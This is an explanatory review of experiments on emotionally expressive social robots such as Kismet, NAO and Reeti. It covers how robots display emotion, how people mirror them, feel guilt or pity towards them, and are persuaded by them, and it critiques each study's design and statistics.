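# Emotionally expressive social robots: what experiments show about mirroring, guilt, storytelling, persuasion and over-trust

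## How robots show emotion and how experiments measure the effect

A social robot is a physical robot built to interact with people through speech, face, gaze or gesture. Social robots work as museum guides, teaching aids, storytellers and companions for children in hospital, and many can display something that people read as joy, sadness, fear or anger. Emotional expression refers to this outward display and does not imply that the robot feels anything. In *Emotion and sociable humanoid robots*, an account of an early expressive robot at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Breazeal (2003) made this distinction by putting the word "emotion" in quotation marks wherever she meant only an analogy with animals and people.

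Researchers in human-robot interaction study how a robot's emotional display affects the person in front of it. That person may like the robot more, follow its story more closely, change an opinion, do what the robot asks, or rely on it more than they should. A display can produce one of these effects without the others, so we can infer little about persuasion or trust from a finding about liking.

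### Channels and robots

Steinhaeusser, Zehe and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the development of an automated robotic storyteller*, treat voice, face and body language as a robot's main ways of showing emotion. Vocal cues are pitch, volume, tempo and pauses. Loud, high, fast speech suggests anger, while quiet, high, slow speech suggests sadness. Body language consists of posture and the gestures that accompany speech. Many robots also have coloured lights. People commonly link red with anger, violet with sadness, yellow with joy and green with fear, but these associations vary between cultures, and the few experiments on coloured eyes have had mixed results.

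Which channels a robot can use depends mostly on where its motors are. Engineers count degrees of freedom, the number of movements a machine can make independently of one another. Five robots recur in the experiments:

- Kismet, Breazeal's robot, is a head about one and a half times the size of an adult's. Of its 21 degrees of freedom, 15 move the eyelids, eyebrows, lips, ears and other features, and the rest direct the gaze and the neck. It babbles instead of speaking words.
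- NAO is a small humanoid with 25 degrees of freedom in its body and none in its face, which is a rigid shell with lights in the eyes.
- Pepper, a larger humanoid on wheels, has the same limitation.
- Reeti is a cartoon-like head with elastic skin, large eyes, movable ears, lights in its cheeks and 15 degrees of freedom. It has no arms or body to gesture with.
- Emys is a head from Wrocław in Poland, with movable eyelids and a face made of discs, the upper and lower of which stand in for brow and jaw.

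An "emotional" NAO therefore raises its arms or hangs its head, while an "emotional" Reeti smiles.

### Two ways to build an expression

Kismet's face follows a point that moves through a space with three dimensions. Arousal is the level of energy, valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and stance runs from withdrawing to approaching. The software tags what the robot senses, such as a looming toy or a praising tone of voice, with a value on each dimension, and the combined values fix the point. Breazeal designed nine facial postures to cover the space. Six sit at the ends of the three axes (high arousal looks like surprise, low arousal like fatigue), and the other three are special postures for anger, fear and disgust. The face on show is a weighted blend:

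$$P_{net} = C_{arousal} + C_{valence} + C_{stance}$$

$$C_{arousal} = \alpha P_{high} + (1-\alpha) P_{low}$$

$$C_{valence} = \beta P_{positive} + (1-\beta) P_{negative}$$

$$C_{stance} = F + (1-\delta)\,(\gamma P_{open} + (1-\gamma) P_{closed})$$

Each $P$ is a posture, and the weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ range from 0 to 1 depending on where the point lies on each axis. $F$ adds the three special postures, each of which contributes only when the point is close to that posture's position in the space, and $\delta$ is the sum of their weights. If someone shakes a toy in front of the robot, arousal rises, valence drops and stance closes, so the point approaches the position for fear. As it does, $\delta$ rises and the grimace of the fear posture gradually replaces the general open-or-closed posture.

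Stance, the third dimension, is disputed. Breazeal added it because anger and fear lie close together on arousal and valence alone, although anger goes with attack and fear with escape. Beck, Cañamero and colleagues (2013), in *Interpretation of Emotional Body Language Displayed by a Humanoid Robot*, object that stance belongs to no accepted psychological model of emotion, and they use only arousal and valence. Tielman, Neerincx and colleagues (2014), in *Adaptive Emotional Expression in Robot-Child Interaction*, also use only these two. Their NAO robot has arousal and valence values that change with the child's emotional state and with events such as winning a game, and it expresses them through voice, posture, eye colour and gesture.

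The timing of an expression matters as well as its shape. Each of Kismet's emotion processes has a lower threshold for changing the face than for triggering action, so the robot looks fearful before it turns away. This gives a person who triggered the response by accident a moment to back off.

The other approach starts from human anatomy. The Facial Action Coding System, which the psychologist Paul Ekman and his colleagues developed, breaks facial movement down into 44 small, visible action units. Joy combines raised cheeks (unit 6), raised lip corners (12) and parted lips (25). Sadness combines raised inner eyebrows (1), lowered brows (4) and lowered lip corners (15). Appel, Lugrin and colleagues (2021), in *The emotional robotic storyteller*, used these combinations for Reeti as far as its motors allowed. Reeti has no cheeks or brows, so it shows joy with raised lip corners, parted lips,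 an upright head and raised ears. It shows sadness with lowered lip corners and with its head, gaze and ears turned down. The team took the ear positions from cartoon characters, including Disney's. They first modelled eight emotions but found some, such as anger, weaker than they wanted. They kept joy and sadness because viewers in a pilot test recognised those two most reliably, so results from this robot concern two opposite and easily read emotions.

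Kismet's method produces in-between faces such as a sly grin. A fixed display like Reeti's produces fewer of them, but an experimenter can replay it identically for every participant and can change the face without changing the voice. Appel and colleagues point out that even trained actors may fail to change only the face, because their tone of voice may shift with their expression.

In newer systems, a language model chooses the robot's expression. Several have the model label each finished reply with an emotion, and the robot then holds one matching face for the whole turn. *Xpress* (Antony, Stiber and Huang, 2025) used GPT-4 to split a story at its emotional turns, describe a suitable face for each part and write the code to animate it. Fifteen adults judged the face appropriate 72 per cent of the time on average, though the figure was 20 per cent for one listener and 95 for others. Preparing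 a 500-word story took about seven minutes. *Emo-H2A* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses no label. It reads arousal and valence directly from the model's hidden states, the internal numbers the model computes for each word or part of a word, and the face starts moving within a second, while the model is still generating the reply. Twenty viewers of silent video named the resulting expressions correctly 85.5 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for expressions the team had tuned by hand.

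### Whether people can read the displays

Experiments on the effects of a robot's emotions depend on people being able to tell what its face is showing. Breazeal tested whether two small groups could recognise Kismet's expressions. Seventeen people, twelve of them children, mostly aged 12, looked at colour photographs of seven expressions and picked the best of ten labels for each, so guessing would have been right 10 per cent of the time. Seven other people, six of them aged 12, watched video clips that included the robot's posture and chose among seven labels, so guessing would have been right 14 per cent of the time.

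| Expression | Correct from photographs (%) | Correct from video (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sorrow | 83 | 86 |
| Joy | 82 | 57 |
| Surprise | 82 | 71 |
| Anger | 77 | 86 |
| Disgust | 71 | 86 |
| Stern | 54 | not shown |
| Fear | 47 | 86 |
| Interest | not shown | 71 |

Every figure is far above chance, and the errors make sense. In the photographs, some people took fear for joy, probably because the lip mechanism curled the corners of the mouth upwards. The average rose from 71 per cent for photographs to 78 per cent for video, and Breazeal suggests that movement makes the expressions easier to read. This is weak evidence, because only seven people watched the videos, so each moved a figure by 14 points, and they had fewer labels to choose from. Both tests were forced-choice, so nobody could answer "none of these", which tends to raise recognition scores.

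A robot without a moving face can convey emotion about as well. Beck and colleagues showed 24 Italian schoolchildren aged 11 to 13 a NAO robot in six emotional poses, each with the head up, straight and down. They counted an emotion as recognised if a child named it correctly in at least one of the three versions, so the chance level was $1 - (5/6)^3$, or 42 per cent. Recognition ranged from 58 per cent for anger to 100 per cent for pride. Head position changed the children's answers for every emotion except fear. With the head down, for example, most children mistook the pride pose for anger.

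Younger children also seem able to read a robot's emotional cues. Rodriguez, Martínez-Otzeta and colleagues (2017), in *Adaptive Emotional Chatting Behavior to Increase the Sociability of Robots*, built a system that lets a humanoid robot express emotions on a scale from sadness to happiness through head and arm movements, eye lights and intonation. According to Lim, Sa and colleagues (2021), in *Subsentence extraction from text using coverage-based deep learning language models*, 26 nine-year-olds who interacted with the robot could tell whether it was expressing happiness or sadness. Lim and colleagues class the study as observational. It had no comparison version of the robot, so it supports the claim that children can read these cues in combination, but cannot show which cue they relied on.

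A robot's movements usually accompany speech, which may convey the emotion by itself. *Effects of Robot Non-Verbal Behaviors on Human Emotion Recognition in Human–Robot Communication* (2026) reports a test of what the movements add. Twelve adults rated the emotion in spoken narratives, and they recognised both joy and sadness more strongly when the robot added gestures, body movement and gaze. But Steinhaeusser and colleagues cite an experiment in which people struggled to read fear, sadness and joy from the way a NAO robot walked.

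### Experimental designs and statistics

Most experiments on emotional robots compare versions of the same machine. In a between-subjects design, each participant meets only one version, chosen at random, and the researchers compare the groups. In a within-subjects design, each participant sees every version, as in Beck's experiment, where every child judged all eighteen poses. This requires fewer people because each serves as their own comparison, but participants who see every version can often guess what the experiment is about.

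A control condition is the version that lacks the feature being tested. If an expressive robot has a stronger effect than a motionless one, the cause may be the emotion or just the movement. Appel and colleagues therefore used two controls, one Reeti robot that only blinked and one that showed joy and sadness in the wrong places.

Researchers often add a manipulation check, a question to establish whether participants noticed the intended difference. It matters most when an experiment finds no effect, because without it researchers can't tell whether the robot's emotional expression didn't influence participants or they didn't notice it.

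In many studies, a hidden person chooses the robot's words or movements while the participant believes the robot is acting alone. This method, called Wizard of Oz, lets researchers study behaviour that no robot can yet produce reliably, so it is unclear whether a robot on the market would have the same effect. Beck's team used a milder form, in which an experimenter in the room triggered the poses from a laptop. Kismet, by contrast, ran on its own software, including when people scolded it.

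Studies usually report the size of a difference between two groups as $d$, the gap between their averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. At $d = 0.8$, the average member of the higher group scores above roughly 79 per cent of the lower group, so the groups still overlap considerably even when the effect is "large".

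The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as big as the one observed if the versions did not really differ. Researchers usually call a result significant when this probability is below 5 per cent ($p < 0.05$). The p-value depends on sample size as well as the size of the effect, so a tiny effect can be significant in a huge sample and a big effect may not be significant in a small one. An experiment with twenty separate outcome measures will produce, on average, about one significant result even if the robot's expression does nothing.

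Statistical power is the chance that an experiment will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Earlier work with Reeti had found large effects, so Appel and colleagues planned for $d = 0.8$ and calculated that 26 people per group would give them 80 per cent power. They recruited 91 students for three groups, which is a respectable number for this field. But with 26 per group, a medium effect of 0.5 would reach significance only about four times in ten, and detecting it with 80 per cent power takes about 64 per group. A null result from a small robot experiment is therefore weak evidence of no effect. When a small experiment does find a significant effect, the effect tends to look bigger than it is.

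### Ratings, attitudes and acts

The most common outcome measure is a rating of the robot. Many teams use the Godspeed questionnaire, which Christoph Bartneck and colleagues published in 2009. People rate the robot between pairs of opposite words, such as machinelike and humanlike or unpleasant and pleasant, and their answers add up to scores on five scales: anthropomorphism (how humanlike the robot seems), animacy (how alive it seems), likeability, perceived intelligence and perceived safety. These scores are easy to collect and compare across studies, but they measure people's impressions of the robot, so a high likeability score does not mean that anyone believed what it said.

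A stated attitude is the opinion a participant reports on the subject the robot discussed, such as whether a product is good or a charity deserves money. It comes closer to measuring persuasion, but it relies on people knowing what they think and reporting it honestly. Participants who suspect an attempt to influence them may keep their answers the same, and others may give the answer they think the experimenter wants.

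An observed act is something the participant does, such as taking an object, giving money or following the robot's directions. Measuring acts avoids the problems of self-report and is the most direct way to study compliance and over-trust. But each person typically contributes one yes or no, which carries less information than a long questionnaire, so more participants are needed. Researchers also can't tell the motive from the act alone, since someone may go along with a robot out of politeness or curiosity without changing their opinion.

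The three measures can give different results within one experiment. When Reeti told a story that promoted an energy bar, matching facial expressions raised the robot's ratings and the share of listeners who took a bar, but did not significantly change what they said about the brand.

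## Affective mirroring between people and robots

Affective mirroring means that a person and a robot match each other's emotional displays, with each responding to the other. Researchers sometimes use the word for four neighbouring effects as well:

- Mimicry is copying in one direction. Someone watching a video of a smiling android tightens the muscle that lifts the cheek, while the android in the video cannot respond at all.
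- Emotional contagion is a shift in a person's own mood towards the emotion on display. After a game with a robot that makes large, quick gestures, a player reports feeling more cheerful, whatever the player's face showed.
- Empathy, as Buracchio, Callegari and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Adaptive Emotional Alignment on Mental State Attribution*, describe it, combines sharing another's emotional state, working out its cause and taking the other's perspective. Someone sees a robot droop after a harsh word, feels sorry for it and connects the drooping with the harsh word.
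- Emotional alignment happens in words. A student tells a robot that exams frighten her, and the robot phrases its next question sympathetically instead of neutrally.

Researchers can establish mimicry by recording a person's face, but to establish emotional contagion they have to measure mood, and to establish mirroring they have to follow both the person and the robot over time.

### Scolding Kismet

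The best-known report of mirroring concerns Kismet, an expressive robot head. In *Recognition of Affective Communicative Intent in Robot-Directed Speech*, Breazeal and Aryananda (2002) asked five women aged 23 to 54 to talk to it in English, Russian, French, German and Indonesian. Each woman had to convey approval, a bid for attention, prohibition and soothing through her tone of voice, and signal when she felt she had got each message across.

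In this study Kismet responded to tone and ignored the words. Its software measured the pitch and energy of each utterance and classified it as one of the four tones or as neutral. Breazeal and Aryananda had trained the software on 726 recordings of two women who often worked with the robot. They filmed the sessions and collected 266 utterances.

All five women watched Kismet's face and posture to judge whether it had "understood", and they repeated themselves with variations until the right expression appeared. During the scolding this could turn into a loop:

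1. The woman scolds the robot with medium force. The software takes about half a second to classify her tone, and the robot's emotion system takes another one or two seconds to respond.
2. Her tone pushes the robot's emotional state towards the unpleasant end of its range, and Kismet dips its head.
3. She lowers her own head and repeats the scolding in a more foreboding voice.
4. The robot's emotional state fades only gradually, so the second scolding adds to what remains of the first. Kismet's head sinks further and it looks more dejected.
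5. The exchange deepens until both have dramatic, matching postures and faces.

Breazeal and Aryananda link this description to trials 19 to 21 in the session of a woman who was new to the robot. Their record of those trials lists fourteen scolding utterances. Kismet looked down, then frowned, then looked down again, and in two of the trials the woman leaned forward and kept talking. The record doesn't include her lowering her head, so we depend on the researchers' description for that detail.

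Kismet lowered its head because its software had classified the woman's tone as scolding, whereas she could see its head drop and lower her own to match. She may also have had a practical reason to become sterner. The software recognised 87 per cent of the scoldings that an observer rated as strong, but only 33 per cent of those rated as medium. A woman who began mildly would often have got little response, and her instructions were to continue until the message got through. Breazeal and Aryananda call the mirroring a technique for adjusting how strongly the message came across. The loop could therefore have been emotional, practical or both.

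The study is small, and Breazeal notes that one of the five women had often interacted with Kismet before. It also had no control condition, such as a Kismet that kept a still face or dipped its head at random. Without one, we can't tell whether the robot's dejected display made the woman lower her head or whether people do this anyway when they scold something small and childlike. The study is good evidence that such a loop can happen, but it doesn't show how often.

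Breazeal distinguishes the mirroring loop from the guilt that several women reported after successfully scolding Kismet. Lim and colleagues later merged the two, defining affective mirroring as the subconscious copying of an emotion and citing the women's apologies and guilt as evidence of it. Breazeal may have encouraged this by calling the women's emotional response "similar" to the robot's. But the women felt guilt, which is a different emotion from the sadness Kismet displayed.

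The distinction between mirroring and guilt matters because they have opposite effects on behaviour. A woman caught up in mirroring scolds harder, while a woman who feels guilty often stops at once. Guilt also isn't evidence that the person and the robot were responding to each other, because a robot that drooped once, on a timer, might produce it.

### Robots that copy people

When a person and a robot mirror each other, their interaction is hard to study because each keeps influencing the other. Experimenters have more control when they vary only what the robot does. In *Improving aspects of empathy and subjective performance for HRI*, Gonsior, Sosnowski and colleagues (2011) had a robot head called EDDIE play a guessing game based on the web game Akinator, asking questions to work out which person the player was thinking of. EDDIE either ignored the player's facial expressions, mirrored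 them, or responded with its own expression, based on a psychological model of social awareness.

In a questionnaire, people reported clearly more empathy towards the two responsive versions of the robot than towards the unresponsive one, and thought the task had gone better with them. Only one of the responsive versions copied the player, so the benefit may come from the robot reacting to people at all rather than from mirroring in particular.

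Gonsior, Sosnowski and colleagues built a robot that adapted to a person's mood both explicitly, by saying it was in the same mood, and implicitly, by adjusting its face and speech to match the person's levels of pleasure, arousal and dominance (the feeling of being in control). Kühnlenz, who had earlier published as Gonsior, and her colleagues later analysed the parts of such a system separately. They found that explicit adaptation significantly affected people's helpfulness and how humanlike and alive the robot seemed. If "explicit" has the same meaning in both papers, a robot's claim to share someone's mood has an effect separate from any copying of the face.

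People seem to enjoy having their emotions mirrored. *Let's be friends!* (2021) tested an animated character on a service robot. Every participant preferred a version that mirrored their emotions and turned towards their face to a version that did neither. They described it as more engaging. Because the study tested the two features only together, the turning may explain some or all of the preference. Participants also noticed that the character sometimes displayed a different emotion from theirs, because the software had misread them.

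Mirroring can also fail because the person doesn't realise the robot is copying them. *Usability of a Robot's Realistic Facial Expressions and Peripherals* (2020) describes a London test in which a robot mirrored autistic children's facial expressions. Of the five children whose reactions the researchers could assess, two made unprompted faces at the robot. The other three made too few expressions for the activity to work, and the robot's jerky movements frightened one of them. The researchers judged mirroring relatively ineffective, largely because the children did not understand it and did not make faces when asked. They recommended starting with exaggerated expressions instead.

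Shen, Rudovic and colleagues, in *Sentiment Apprehension in Human-Robot Interaction with NAO*, tested whether a robot could do better than just copying a person's emotions. They randomly assigned 32 people to two versions of a game called Mimic-Me. In both, the player made a face and NAO imitated the emotion with gestures, sounds and eye lights. In the second version, NAO also watched the player's face after its imitation and said it hoped it had done well. If it detected a smile or laughter, it added that it thought it had done well and thanked the player. Everyone could play as many rounds as they liked.

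| | Mimicry only | Mimicry plus response to the player's attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Average rounds played | 5.75 | 7.94 |
| Average time with the robot (seconds) | 228 | 389 |

The difference in time was statistically significant, but the difference in rounds was not (p ≈ 0.07). Nearly half of the additional time came from the extra remarks, which made each round longer. On these averages, a round took about 40 seconds in the first version and 49 in the second.

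The two groups of players did not differ in how engaging they rated their game. They favoured the responsive version only after trying both, with median ratings of +2 and +3 on a scale from −5 to +5. Shen and colleagues suspect that the novelty of meeting a humanoid robot had hidden the difference. Alternatively, players who had just tried both versions may have guessed which one the researchers hoped they would prefer.

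Every version of the experiment included mimicry, so it can't show whether mimicry itself holds people's attention. It also doesn't isolate the effect of NAO's ability to read attitudes, because the robot in the second version also talked more and thanked people. A robot that thanked every player regardless of their expression might have kept them just as long.

### People who copy robots

In *Perception of Social Robots as Communication Partners in Healthcare for Older Adults* (2026), participants answered questions from a robot and from a human partner, and smiled about as readily at both. A happy expression appeared at the start of the conversation in 21 cases with the robot and 22 with the human, and took up more than half of the conversation in 14 cases with the robot and 13 with the human. The paper interprets this as people returning the robot's expressions. But people also smile out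 of politeness when a conversation starts, so similar amounts of smiling don't establish that participants were copying the robot. The facial labels can also mislead, because many of the expressions classed as "sad" or "disgust" appeared while participants were concentrating on a question.

Hofree, Ruvolo and colleagues (2014), in *Bridging the Mechanical and the Human Mind*, measured copying more directly. They placed electrodes over the cheek muscle used in smiling and the brow muscle used in frowning. Their robot was an android head and shoulders that looked like Albert Einstein, with skin-like material and 31 motors.

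In the first of two studies, students watched six-second videos of the android and of a person of matching age making happy and angry faces, without being asked to copy them. The muscle analysis included 29 of the 48 students. The researchers excluded those with corrupt recordings, those who already knew the android or the person, and five who had guessed the study's purpose. The students copied both of the person's expressions, starting within the first second. Only those who had rated the android as relatively humanlike copied its smile, and they did so more weakly. Nobody reliably copied its anger. When the researchers then told the students to imitate what they saw, they copied both of the android's expressions, so unreadable faces don't explain the earlier results.

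In the second study, participants were in the same room as the android, and this time they spontaneously matched its expressions, although they found it unsettling and knew it had no intentions. A separate group of 203 students who met the android face to face rated it an average of 6.8 out of 9 for creepiness and 5.7 for human likeness, and attributed almost no mental life to it.

This result counts against the theory that people copy a face in order to simulate the mind behind it, which predicts that nobody would copy a machine they believe to be mindless. Two other explanations fit the result. People may copy a smile out of motor habit, because they have so often smiled while seeing one that the sight now triggers the movement. Or seeing a smile may make them feel slightly better, and that feeling produces the smile. Only the second explanation involves emotional contagion. An experiment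 with a smiling android can't distinguish between them, since both predict a smile in return. An experiment with a fearful android might, because motor copying should produce a fearful face, while a bad feeling could produce a frown.

To study mood contagion, Xu (2015), in *Affective Body Language of Humanoid Robots*, asked about the mood of 36 students who played an imitation game with the robot NAO. NAO performed a sequence of arm movements, and the student repeated it. In one session NAO moved in a "positive" way, with large, fast gestures and a raised head. In the other, its gestures were small and slow and its head was lowered. Its speech stayed neutral and its eye lights were off. Every student played both sessions, but half of the students had easy sequences and half had difficult ones. A hidden operator judged whether each imitation was correct.

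Students in the easy game reported feeling more positive and more energetic with the positive robot than with the negative one. In the difficult game, the robot's mood made no significant difference to how students said they felt, but they scored higher with the negative robot. Xu had predicted the higher scores because psychological research suggests that a neutral or negative mood helps people attend to detail.

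Xu interprets both results as contagion, but each has another possible explanation. Slower gestures may be easier to remember, which would raise scores without any change of mood. The students rated their mood for both sessions only at the end, after seeing the contrast between the two robots and while rating the robot's mood on a similar scale, which may have influenced their answers. They also imitated NAO's arm movements throughout the game. Some picked up its lively or sluggish style, and moving in a lively way might itself improve mood. Xu thinks imitation could have strengthened the effect but not created it, and proposes testing a task without it.

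In a pilot analysis of the session videos, two coders looked for emotion in the students' faces and bodies and found no significant differences. The students mostly smiled when they made a mistake. Xu therefore has evidence that reported mood changed, but without a visible change in expression. Hofree and colleagues did find evidence of a change in expression, but they can't say whether mood changed too.

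People may show more emotion to a robot than to a person. Shahverdi, Rousso and colleagues, in *Emotionally Specific Backchanneling in Social Human-Robot Interaction and Human-Human Interaction*, studied backchannels, the nods, sounds and facial expressions listeners make in response to a speaker. Twenty-eight people each heard a happy and a sad story, half of them from a woman and half from Furhat, a robot with an animated face projected onto a mask. A hidden operator controlled the robot. Contrary to what the researchers expected, listeners produced more emotional responses with the robot (11.9 on average) than with the woman (5.0). The number of neutral responses, such as plain nods, did not differ significantly.

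Many of the listeners' emotional expressions did not match what they were hearing. Across both storytellers, about half of the emotional responses to the sad story were positive. Some listeners may have been smiling at the storyteller or at the oddness of the situation, rather than reflecting the story. The only human storyteller was a woman reading from a tablet, so the gap may partly reflect her delivery.

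### Matching a person's feelings in words

Buracchio and colleagues tested whether emotional alignment changes what people think of a robot, how they talk to it and whether it persuades them. They randomly assigned 27 university students to an emotionally aligned NAO robot and 15 to a neutral one. The robot interviewed each student for 15 to 20 minutes about study habits, sleep and caffeine. The aligned group was larger because the team expected to discard some of its interviews.

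After each answer, software transcribed the student's words, translated them into English and estimated which emotion they expressed. The aligned NAO then chose among eight versions of its next line, one for each basic emotion. The team had written these in advance with ChatGPT and checked their emotional tone. NAO's eyes also changed colour to fit the emotion. The neutral NAO followed a fixed script with its eye lights off. Both robots presented themselves as fellow students and cited the same kind of research: that students should sleep seven to nine hours, and that two to four cups of coffee a day may help while more can reduce sleep.

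Five of the aligned interviews failed for technical reasons. The team dropped three more because three human judges found that NAO had matched the student's emotion less than 75 per cent of the time. That left 19 aligned interviews to compare with all 15 neutral ones.

The clearest differences were in how students saw the robot. They answered one questionnaire about its mental abilities and another about how empathic it seemed. In the table, t is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the uncertainty in that difference. Some of the paper's p-values don't match its t-values, so the last column gives p-values calculated from t and the group sizes.

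| What students attributed to NAO | Aligned | Neutral | t | Published p | p implied by t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and understanding | 25.5 | 21.5 | 2.12 | 0.001 | 0.04 |
| Emotions | 20.0 | 15.1 | 2.30 | 0.0 | 0.03 |
| Desires and intentions | 21.9 | 19.3 | 1.16 | 0.048 | 0.25 |
| Emotional responsiveness | 29.1 | 22.3 | 3.43 | 0.00 | 0.002 |
| Understanding and trust | 19.4 | 15.5 | 2.46 | 0.0003 | 0.02 |

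Four of the five differences hold up, the exception being desires and intentions. The scoring of the first three rows is unclear, because the paper describes each as running from 0 to 10. The result for emotional responsiveness is the strongest, with an effect size of about $d = 1.2$. It probably overstates how well the technology works, because the team excluded interviews in which NAO misread people and so measured only the effect of successful alignment. One excluded student had complained that the robot did not fully understand the answers. The aligned NAO also claimed to have feelings, such as frustration, so students may have credited it with emotions because it talked about having them.

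Three judges rated every student reply for emotion and personal disclosure, and alignment made no overall difference to either. Buracchio and colleagues point to two of the twelve turns where the aligned group's replies were more emotional, and two others where they were more personal. With 24 comparisons, chance alone would produce about one such result. The figures are also doubtful because the neutral group's average emotion ratings for the two more emotional turns are 0.5 and 0.8, below the scale's minimum of 1.

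To measure persuasion, the study asked students to rate their agreement with six statements before and after the interview. Their views on sleep did not change significantly in either group. The paper reports one significant change, a rise in the aligned group's agreement that moderate caffeine helps performance, from 2.9 to 3.6 on a seven-point scale. But the p-value it gives for this change is 0.158, which is not significant.

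The students' choices from the drinks offered afterwards don't suggest persuasion either. About 54 per cent of the aligned group chose something with caffeine, compared with 27 per cent of the neutral group, a difference that was not significant. When asked, 20 per cent of the aligned group and 47 per cent of the neutral group said they avoided coffee because of the conversation. The only hint of persuasion came from an open question about study strategies. Eight of the original 27 students in the aligned group were willing to change theirs, and none of the 15 in the neutral group was. An exact test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.04, which is weak evidence from one question among so many outcomes.

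The small sample could easily explain the lack of persuasion. With groups of 19 and 15, an experiment has only about a 30 per cent chance of detecting a medium effect ($d = 0.5$), and reaches 80 per cent only when the effect is around $d = 1$. This experiment could therefore detect a large change in how empathic a robot seems, but would usually miss changes of opinion after one short conversation, which are likely to be smaller.

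Prior agreement may plausibly explain the result for the sleep statements. Most students presumably already know that tiredness harms their work, and someone who starts near the top of the scale has little room to move up. Buracchio and colleagues don't give the starting scores for these items, so readers can't check this. Prior agreement can't explain the caffeine result, because agreement there started at 2.9 out of 7 and rose somewhat. More likely, the groups were too small to distinguish that rise from chance.

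The comparison was also a demanding test of alignment because both robots gave the same advice and backed it with research. About half of each group said they had learned something new, so any effect of alignment had to come on top of the effect of the facts. Alignment also matched NAO's tone to what the student had just expressed, which need not make the advice itself more convincing. The students clearly noticed the alignment, so the null result cannot be explained by a failure to notice it. The experiment is good evidence that people can find a robot more empathic without opening up to it more, but it does not settle whether alignment has a small or medium effect on persuasion. Other experiments with emotional appeals have tested that question more directly.

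## Guilt and pity towards a robot that looks hurt

Guilt is the feeling of having done something wrong. Pity is sorrow or concern for someone who seems to be suffering, whoever caused it. A robot can also display guilt, for instance by hanging its head after breaking a rule, and the person watching may feel neither guilt nor pity.

Guilt and pity are hard to separate. Someone who shakes a robot and hears it whimper may feel guilty and sorry for it at once, and a questionnaire that measures only whether they felt bad won't distinguish the two. The terminology is also confusing. Psychologists often call this kind of pity sympathy, and *Sympathy as a Lens for Human–Robot Interaction* (Tolj, Neef and Bruno, 2026) contrasts this "feeling for" another with empathy, which is "feeling as" another. The paper cites a criticism that many robot studies of "empathy" really measure sympathy. One such study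 asked viewers how sorry they felt for the protagonist.

### Apologies to Kismet

Some of the women who scolded Kismet apologised to it and said they felt "terrible" or "guilty". Breazeal had modelled Kismet's exchanges with people on those between infants and parents. She cites the argument that emotional displays evolved partly to influence others, as when a baby's crying prompts adults to care for it. A robot that droops when someone scolds it may prompt the same caring response.

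But the study had no control condition, so these remarks are only observations. A woman who said she felt terrible may have felt guilt, may have felt pity and called it guilt, or may have been making conversation with the researchers.

An apology is even weaker evidence of guilt. In *Human strategies for correcting 'human-robot' errors during a laundry sorting task* (2025), people directed a robot that sometimes made deliberate mistakes. They said "sorry" 31 times on items with a mistake and 15 times on items without one, although nothing had hurt the robot. Some thought their own instructions had caused the error. They also said "please" more often on items with a mistake (420 times against 244), so part of the increase in apologies may come from having to talk more when something went wrong.

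Participants do report guilt in experiments with a comparison group. *It was Tragic* (2025), a study of how people react to a robot's shutdown, summarises two of these. In a 2007 experiment, participants met either a "smart" or a "stupid" robot and then had to destroy it with a hammer. Those who destroyed the smart one reported negative emotions, including guilt and shame. In a 2023 experiment, participants felt guiltier after destroying a robot than after destroying an unresponsive object. A robot differs from an object in many ways, including how expensive it looks, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of emotional expression.

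### Watching someone else hurt a robot

People who watch a video of a robot being hurt have done nothing to it, so any distress they feel is closer to pity than to guilt. *An Experimental Study on Emotional Reactions Towards a Robot* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues, 2012) used Pleo, a toy dinosaur robot. Each participant watched one video of a person treating Pleo kindly and another of a person torturing it. Some had played with Pleo for ten minutes beforehand, and the others had never seen it.

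Bushwick reports in *Human Hearts Bleed for Abused Robots* that forty people took part in the experiment, and that the robot Pleo cried and choked in the torture video but purred and babbled in the friendly one. The torture video raised viewers' physiological arousal. They also reported more negative and fewer positive feelings after it, and expressed concern for the robot. Playing with Pleo for ten minutes beforehand made no difference, though that may be too short to form any attachment. Unpleasant noises could raise arousal by themselves, so the concern viewers expressed is better evidence of pity than their arousal.

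In a follow-up, 14 people watched similar videos in a brain scanner. They responded similarly to affection towards a person and towards the robot, but the apparent abuse of a person concerned them more than the abuse of the robot.

How much empathy people feel for a robot also depends on its form. Tolj and her colleagues describe an experiment with seven targets, in which people reported the most empathy for a cat, a moderate amount for humanlike and animal-like robots, and little or none for machine-like robots and objects such as a smartphone. *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025) found a similar pattern in viewers' own words. Those who watched someone mistreat a six-legged "spider" robot often commented on its technical abilities, but many felt for it anyway and called their reaction surprising or illogical.

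People may attribute pain to a robot even if it doesn't display any. In *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* (Wieringa, Müller and colleagues, 2024), participants attributed a greater capacity for pain to a robot when they had seen someone harm it than when they had seen it unharmed. The researchers found no evidence that this effect was stronger for a robot that could detect and simulate emotions.

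Reactions outside the laboratory are harder to interpret. Tolj and colleagues collected 103,413 YouTube comments on videos of people kicking, mocking or obstructing robots, and had six computer models label each comment as positive, negative or neutral. All six gave the same label to only 27,427 comments, about 27 per cent. A negative label is also ambiguous, because the commenter may pity the robot, dislike the person kicking it or fear a robot uprising.

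### Distress and objections

Pity doesn't necessarily stop people from harming a robot. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, an experimenter told participants to give another person, the "learner", increasingly strong electric shocks, which were fake. Bartneck, Chioke and colleagues (2005), in *Robot Abuse*, repeated the experiment with a robot as the learner. According to the summary by Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, every participant gave the robot the maximum shock of 450 volts, compared with 40 per cent in the matching experiment with a human learner. The participants showed compassion for the robot and were visibly uncomfortable, but they obeyed the experimenter.

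People may behave differently when nobody is pressing them to continue. *Emotionally Expressive Robots* (Zibetti, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2014 experiment by Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz as evidence that a robot's distress can dissuade adults from giving unethical commands. Two follow-ups from the same laboratory examined what makes a protest effective. In *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks* (Briggs, Gessell and colleagues, 2014), a small robot objected to a command, and initial results showed no significant difference in people's behaviour whether the robot was humanoid or not. In *When Robots Object*, Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz concluded that a protest in words can work without a voice. If so, people may be responding mainly to the content of the objection, and a hurt-looking body or a trembling voice may add little.

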